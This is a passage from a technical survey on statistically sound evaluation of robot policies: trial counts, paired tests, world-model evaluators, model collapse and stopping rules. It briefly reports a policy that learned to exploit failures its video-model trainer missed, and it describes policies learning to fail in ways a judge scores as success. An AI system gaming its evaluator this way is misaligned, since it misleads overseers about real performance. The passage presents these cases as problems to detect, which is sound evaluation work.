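The result also depends on the policy chosen for comparison. If two policies learn from the same 20 human demonstrations and only one also learns from generated episodes, a reliable difference in their performance shows what the generated episodes contributed. Kim and colleagues had no such control for GPT-6 Astra's recordings. A third policy, trained on the same 20 demonstrations plus as many more as people could have recorded in the time they spent running the loop, can show whether the loop was worth the effort.

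Before the first trial, the team should write down what counts as success. Testers should alternate between the policies so that changing light or a warm motor affects each policy equally. They should not know which policy is running.

### How many trials does a comparison need?

Suppose one policy succeeds in a fraction p₁ of n₁ trials and another in a fraction p₂ of n₂ trials. The 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

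1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the policy trained partly on Astra's recordings and the one trained only on human demonstrations each succeeded in 41 of 80 trials. With so few trials, the first policy's true success rate could still be up to about 15 percentage points higher or lower than the second's.

This formula is unreliable when there are very few successes, as in AutoRT's picking test, with 3 of 24 for the retrained policy and 0 of 24 for the original. Counting the possible ways to share out the three successes gives the one-in-eight chance, mentioned earlier, that equally good policies would produce this result:

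(24 × 23 × 22) / (48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.12

The chance that all three would belong to the same policy, no matter which, is twice that. Even the policy that failed 24 times in a row could have a true success rate of up to about 12%.

To plan a test, a team can estimate how many trials each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

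| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | about 36 |
| 60% and 70% | about 353 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |

For the second row, Gao and colleagues give 356 trials per policy, using a slightly different approximation. At two minutes per trial, testing both policies would take about 24 hours. Most teams run far fewer trials, and Navasardyan and colleagues note that comparisons typically use 20 to 30 real trials per policy. Results for individual tasks are even less reliable. For a success rate near 50%, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points with 10 trials and about 10 with 100.

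A Bayesian calculation can make the remaining doubt easier to understand. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy makes pancakes successfully in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. If every success rate was equally plausible before the trials, the lower-scoring policy still has an 11% chance of being the better one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses this example to argue that evaluations need a minimum number of trials as well as good reporting.

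Testing both policies from the same starting positions makes each trial more informative. Suppose that in 60 scenes, both policies succeed in 30 and both fail in 15. Only the new policy succeeds in 12, and only the old one in 3. The new policy then succeeds in 42 scenes and the old one in 33, a difference of 15 percentage points. The formula for separate trials gives a margin of error of 17 points. But only the 15 scenes with different outcomes can show which policy is better. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only 3.5% of the time.

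Teams can also stop the trials early if they use a sequential test, which corrects for checking the results repeatedly. Someone who instead recalculates an ordinary margin of error after every trial and stops at the first favourable result will find many differences that don't exist. Gao and colleagues cite a sequential test that cuts the number of trials by up to 32% with no loss of reliability.

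### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that one trial doesn't affect the next. If a robot works without resets, a cup it knocks over in one job may block several later ones. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, therefore recommends treating a whole run as the unit of analysis, or accounting for the links between jobs. With m jobs per run and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, n jobs are worth only about

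n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For five runs of 20 jobs and a correlation of 0.1, that is 34 trials instead of 100. The true uncertainty may be larger, because five runs are too few to estimate the correlation well.

Choosing the best of several policies introduces another error. If a team tests five policies with the same true success rate of 50%, using 20 trials each, the best one will score about 63% on average. Its score will probably fall if the team tests it again. The team should therefore run fresh trials on the chosen policy and report only those results.

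### Sharing and automating real trials

A single laboratory can test policies only in the rooms and with the objects it has. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads testing across seven universities that all use the same type of robot arm. Evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks. A server sends them two policies without identifying them, and they run both from closely matched starting positions. They score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, say which they preferred and explain why.

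To turn these preferences into a ranking, the researchers start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each policy has an ability θ and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A difference of 1 in ability gives the better policy a 73% chance of winning. The statistical model also includes terms for task difficulty, because two policies both failing at a very hard task is little evidence of which is better.

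The RoboArena study collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched this full test better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check probably favoured RoboArena somewhat, because the full test used the same scenes as the paired comparisons, while the conventional evaluation used others. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also criticises the study for reporting no confidence intervals.

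A ranking doesn't show whether a policy is good enough to use, because the best of seven may still fail most of the time. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of scenes makes it hard to test one change at a time, such as a new camera angle. A team deciding whether to run another round therefore also needs its own controlled trials.

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automates testing with a learned success classifier, a policy that resets the scene and software that restarts failed motors. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work, which includes collecting about 1,000 example images for the classifier and 100 demonstrations for the reset policy.

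Across five tasks and six policies, AutoEval's success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from tests run by people. Realistic simulation was less reliable. For example, one policy often succeeded at putting an aubergine in a sink on the real robot but did very poorly at it in the simulator. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations was misleading, because policies with lower error tended to perform worse on the real robot.

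People had to intervene three times during a 24-hour run of about 850 attempts. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this saved more than 99% of the human time, but that leaves out the setup and the time someone spends on call. In a separate nine-part test of one policy, scores began to fall after about eight hours, which they attribute to overheating motors. They now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. Without pauses, a team that tested the old policy in the morning and the new one in the evening could blame the latest round of training for a drop in scores caused by hot motors.

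In a close check of 50 attempts, AutoEval wrongly counted three as successes after the reset had failed. These errors could raise a measured success rate by six percentage points, more than many individual rounds of training are likely to add.

### Testing in a world model

A world model can also test a policy without a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes evaluating the model by how closely its predicted success rates follow the real ones across a set of policies. *ProWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026), and Yin and colleagues, who built PlayWorld, measured this, with the following results.

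| Test | What it covered | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| Two other world models, tested in *ProWorld* | The same 12 combinations | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Yin and colleagues | 18 policies, 20 real trials each | 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies on 4 tasks | 0.89 (average over tasks) |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

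The last test was easier than it looks because the world model received the sequence of movements from each session, so the policy never had to respond to a predicted image. In ordinary use, the policy reacts to the model's mistakes, and the errors can build up.

A high correlation can also hide large errors. *ProWorld*'s predictions follow the line

predicted = 0.82 × real + 10.5

in percentage points. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 84%. Before the researchers added failed attempts to the training data, the model overestimated weak policies even more. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar error in a world model that invented successful endings after failed grasps, although that test used a physics simulator as the reference. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier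 than they really were.

The correlation depends on how much the tested policies differ. If s is the spread (standard deviation) of their true success rates and e is the typical size of the evaluator's errors, then roughly

r = s / √(s² + e²)

When the policies being compared have a spread of 25 points and the evaluator's errors are 8 points, the correlation is 0.95. Successive versions of one policy may have a spread of only 5 points, which lowers the same evaluator's correlation to 0.53. A world model may therefore be accurate enough to separate good policies from bad ones but not accurate enough to show whether the latest round helped.

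A world model that is accurate on one task may not be accurate on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on a humanoid's attempts to sweep up rubbish and collect clothes. The most accurate model varied with the task and with what the test measured.

A safer approach is to combine many simulated trials with a smaller number of real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to compute confidence intervals that remain valid when the simulator is wrong. In a common form of this approach, the team tests some scenes in both simulation and reality, then uses the average difference to correct the success rate from the larger set of simulated trials. Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 scenes tested both ways, it succeeds 72% of the time in simulation and 58% in reality. The difference is 14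 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 14 = 56%.

According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this kind of correction reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, but doesn't reduce it at all when they are unrelated. World models can help a team decide which policies to test on the robot, but they can't yet replace the final test.

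### What happens when a model trains on its own output

Each new round may use data that the previous round's models produced. Repeated training on such data can cause model collapse in generative models, where the output loses variety and accuracy from one generation of models to the next.

A bell curve shows the basic mechanism. Suppose it describes where cups stand on a table. Draw n positions from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw n positions from the new curve, and repeat. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so the fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average. If the fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, its expected value shrinks each round by the factor

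(n − 1)/n

After k rounds, the expected variance is ((n − 1)/n)^k times the original variance. The last column of the table shows a variant in which each round uses ten samples, two newly drawn from the original curve and eight from the latest fit.

| Round | 10 own samples | 100 own samples | 8 own samples and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 84% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 81% |
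| 5 | 59% | 95% | 79% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 77% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 77% |

The centre of the curve moves too. If the positions originally had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, ten rounds with ten of the model's own samples in each would reduce it to about 6 centimetres, and the centre would typically have moved by 8 centimetres. The last model would place cups in a smaller area that might not be in the middle of the table.

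Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the average shrinkage, but in a typical run the variance still drifts towards zero, because positions that one round happens to miss can't return later. With two real samples per round, the variance settles at about 77% of its original value.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion for a much wider class of models. If α is the share of real data in each round, one part of their upper limit on the error after i rounds grows in proportion to

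(1 − (1 − α)^i) / α

Without real data, this quantity equals the number of rounds, so it reaches 100 after 100 rounds. If 20% of the training data is real, it never exceeds 5. The result holds only for models whose output changes little when one training example changes, and it gives an upper bound on the error, not an estimate of it. Fu and colleagues also find that adding more generated data helps each generation learn from its mixture but moves later generations further from the original data.

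Several models may also train on one another's output, as in a loop with a separate proposer, video model and policy. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network of arrows from each data source to the models that learn from it. For the statistical models it analyses, errors stay under control if every model gets information from a reliable source, either directly or through other models. A model collapses if it learns from other models that get no information from a reliable source in either way.

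Researchers disagree about how much generated data is safe, partly because they define collapse differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that even a small share can cause collapse. Wu and colleagues say that a model has collapsed if it is much less accurate than one trained on the same amount of real data. By that standard, a collapsed robot policy could still be useful if nobody could afford to collect that much real data. In practice, a robotics team mainly needs to know whether the latest policy is better than the previous one.

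### What physics corrects, and what it doesn't

When a robot attempts a task in the real world, the recording includes the physical result as well as the model's output. If the policy predicts that a loose grip will hold and the cup falls, the fall is information that did not come from any model. Real attempts therefore have a stabilising effect that is missing when a chatbot trains on its own text.

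The protection depends on the route. A video model retrained on its own videos is most like the bell curve example, and its false grasps can reappear in the next round. A physics simulator computes the same results in every round, so it doesn't drift, but its friction errors remain.

Physics doesn't determine which tasks are proposed, either. If the proposer suggests cups much more often than saucepans, every round will contain mostly cups. Leaving the proposer unchanged keeps this bias from getting worse but doesn't correct it. Wu and colleagues' theory treats a model that never updates as a stable source, but it also assumes that every model started with data from the right distribution.

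Keeping only successful attempts can make the data less varied, even when each recording is accurate. Suppose a robot practises equally often on drawers with projecting and recessed handles, and succeeds 60% of the time on projecting handles and 30% on recessed ones. Recessed handles then make up a third of the saved successes. If the team chooses each round's tasks in proportion to the previous round's successes, the share of recessed handles falls to 20% after the second round and 11% after the third, even if the robot's success rates stay the same. Fixing the number of attempts for each type of handle in advance prevents this.

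The judge's errors also carry over into the next round. If the judge counts cups left on the drawer's edge as successes, the next policy leaves more of them there, and the judge has more chances to repeat the mistake.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, mostly on language models, and found that gains depended on the strength of the check on the output. Checks ranged from formal proofs, the strongest, to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest. By the same reasoning, a team should trust a gripper sensor or a person's audit over a judge that shares the proposer's weaknesses.

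### Gains from one round to the next

Google DeepMind's RoboCat (2023) was an early robot system that ran the whole cycle. For each new task, people recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. A copy of the policy learned from these and then practised the task about 10,000 times, and the next general version learned from all the data. After training on 500 demonstrations of each unfamiliar task, the first version succeeded 36% of the time and the final version more than twice as often. But the final version had also learned from a wider range of tasks, so practice alone may not explain the gain.

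World-VLA-Loop, in which a policy practises inside a video model, provides figures for each round. Combining its two real tasks gives 60 trials per version:

| Version | Successes | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 12 of 60 (20%) | |
| After one round | 23 of 60 (38%) | 18 points, ± 16 |
| After two rounds | 31 of 60 (52%) | 13 points, ± 18 |

The total gain of 32 points is well outside its margin of 16. A reliable test of the second round's gain would need about 215 trials per version. SOAR's robots and PlayWorld's policies also improved with practice, but neither result shows whether a second or third round would improve them further.

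A round can also make a policy worse. Yin and colleagues had a policy practise in a video model trained only on human demonstrations, and the policy learned to exploit failures that the model did not detect. Training became unstable, and success on the real robot fell.

Gains usually shrink as the easy errors disappear, so each round tends to need a larger test than the one before. A team that can run only 60 trials per version could test after every second or third round, when the accumulated change is large enough to measure. It should still check for safety problems after every round.

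### When to stop

The simplest reason to stop is that another round would take more time and money than the likely improvement is worth. If people could get the same improvement by spending an afternoon recording demonstrations, they should do that instead. Some warning signs are reasons to stop earlier, even if the overall success rate is still rising.

| Warning sign | How to detect it | What to do |
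|---|---|---|
| Judged success rises but audited success doesn't | People label a random sample from every round | Replace or retrain the judge, and relabel the data |
| The tasks become narrower | Count successes by task, object and room | Set quotas for neglected tasks |
| Older skills get worse | Repeat a fixed set of old tasks | Add the old data again, or return to an earlier version |
| Safety stops become more frequent | Count stops per 1,000 attempts and per hour near people | Suspend practice near people |

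The first sign follows directly from how judges make mistakes. If the policy really succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, and the judge accepts a fraction s of successes and f of failures, the judged success rate is

ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose the robot succeeds in half of its attempts (p = 0.5), and the judge counts 77% of successes (s = 0.77) and 23% of failures (f = 0.23) as successes. The judged success rate is 50%, which happens to be correct. If the policy then learns to fail in ways that look more like success, and f rises to 0.40, the judged rate rises to 58.5% even though the robot is no better. When people audit 100 attempts from each round, the margin of error on the change in success rate is about 14 points, so they would need to audit several hundred per round to confirm a discrepancy of 8.5 points.

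To measure narrowing, a team can calculate the effective number of tasks:

1 / (q₁² + q₂² + … )

where each q is one task's share of the successful episodes. Twenty equally common tasks give a value of 20. If one task grows to half of the successes and the other 19 share the rest equally, the value falls to 3.8, although all 20 names are still on the list. Xie and Hu report that performance on rare cases tends to deteriorate early in a collapse, so the team should also test a few unusual objects separately.

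A robot can also lose older skills through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks overwrites what a model learned before. Xie and Hu distinguish this from collapse. A robot that has practised opening drawers for a month may forget how to fold towels even if people supplied all its drawer data. Detecting such a loss requires testing enough old tasks. A drop from 18 to 15 successes in 20 trials of one task could easily be chance, but the same drop in each of ten tasks would be clear evidence of a loss.

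Safety stops warrant action on weaker evidence than these statistical standards require. If the number of stops rises from 4 to 10 over the same number of attempts, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 9% of the time. A similar result would be weak evidence that a new policy is better at stacking cups, but here it is enough reason to keep people away from the robot until someone has watched the recordings of all ten stops.
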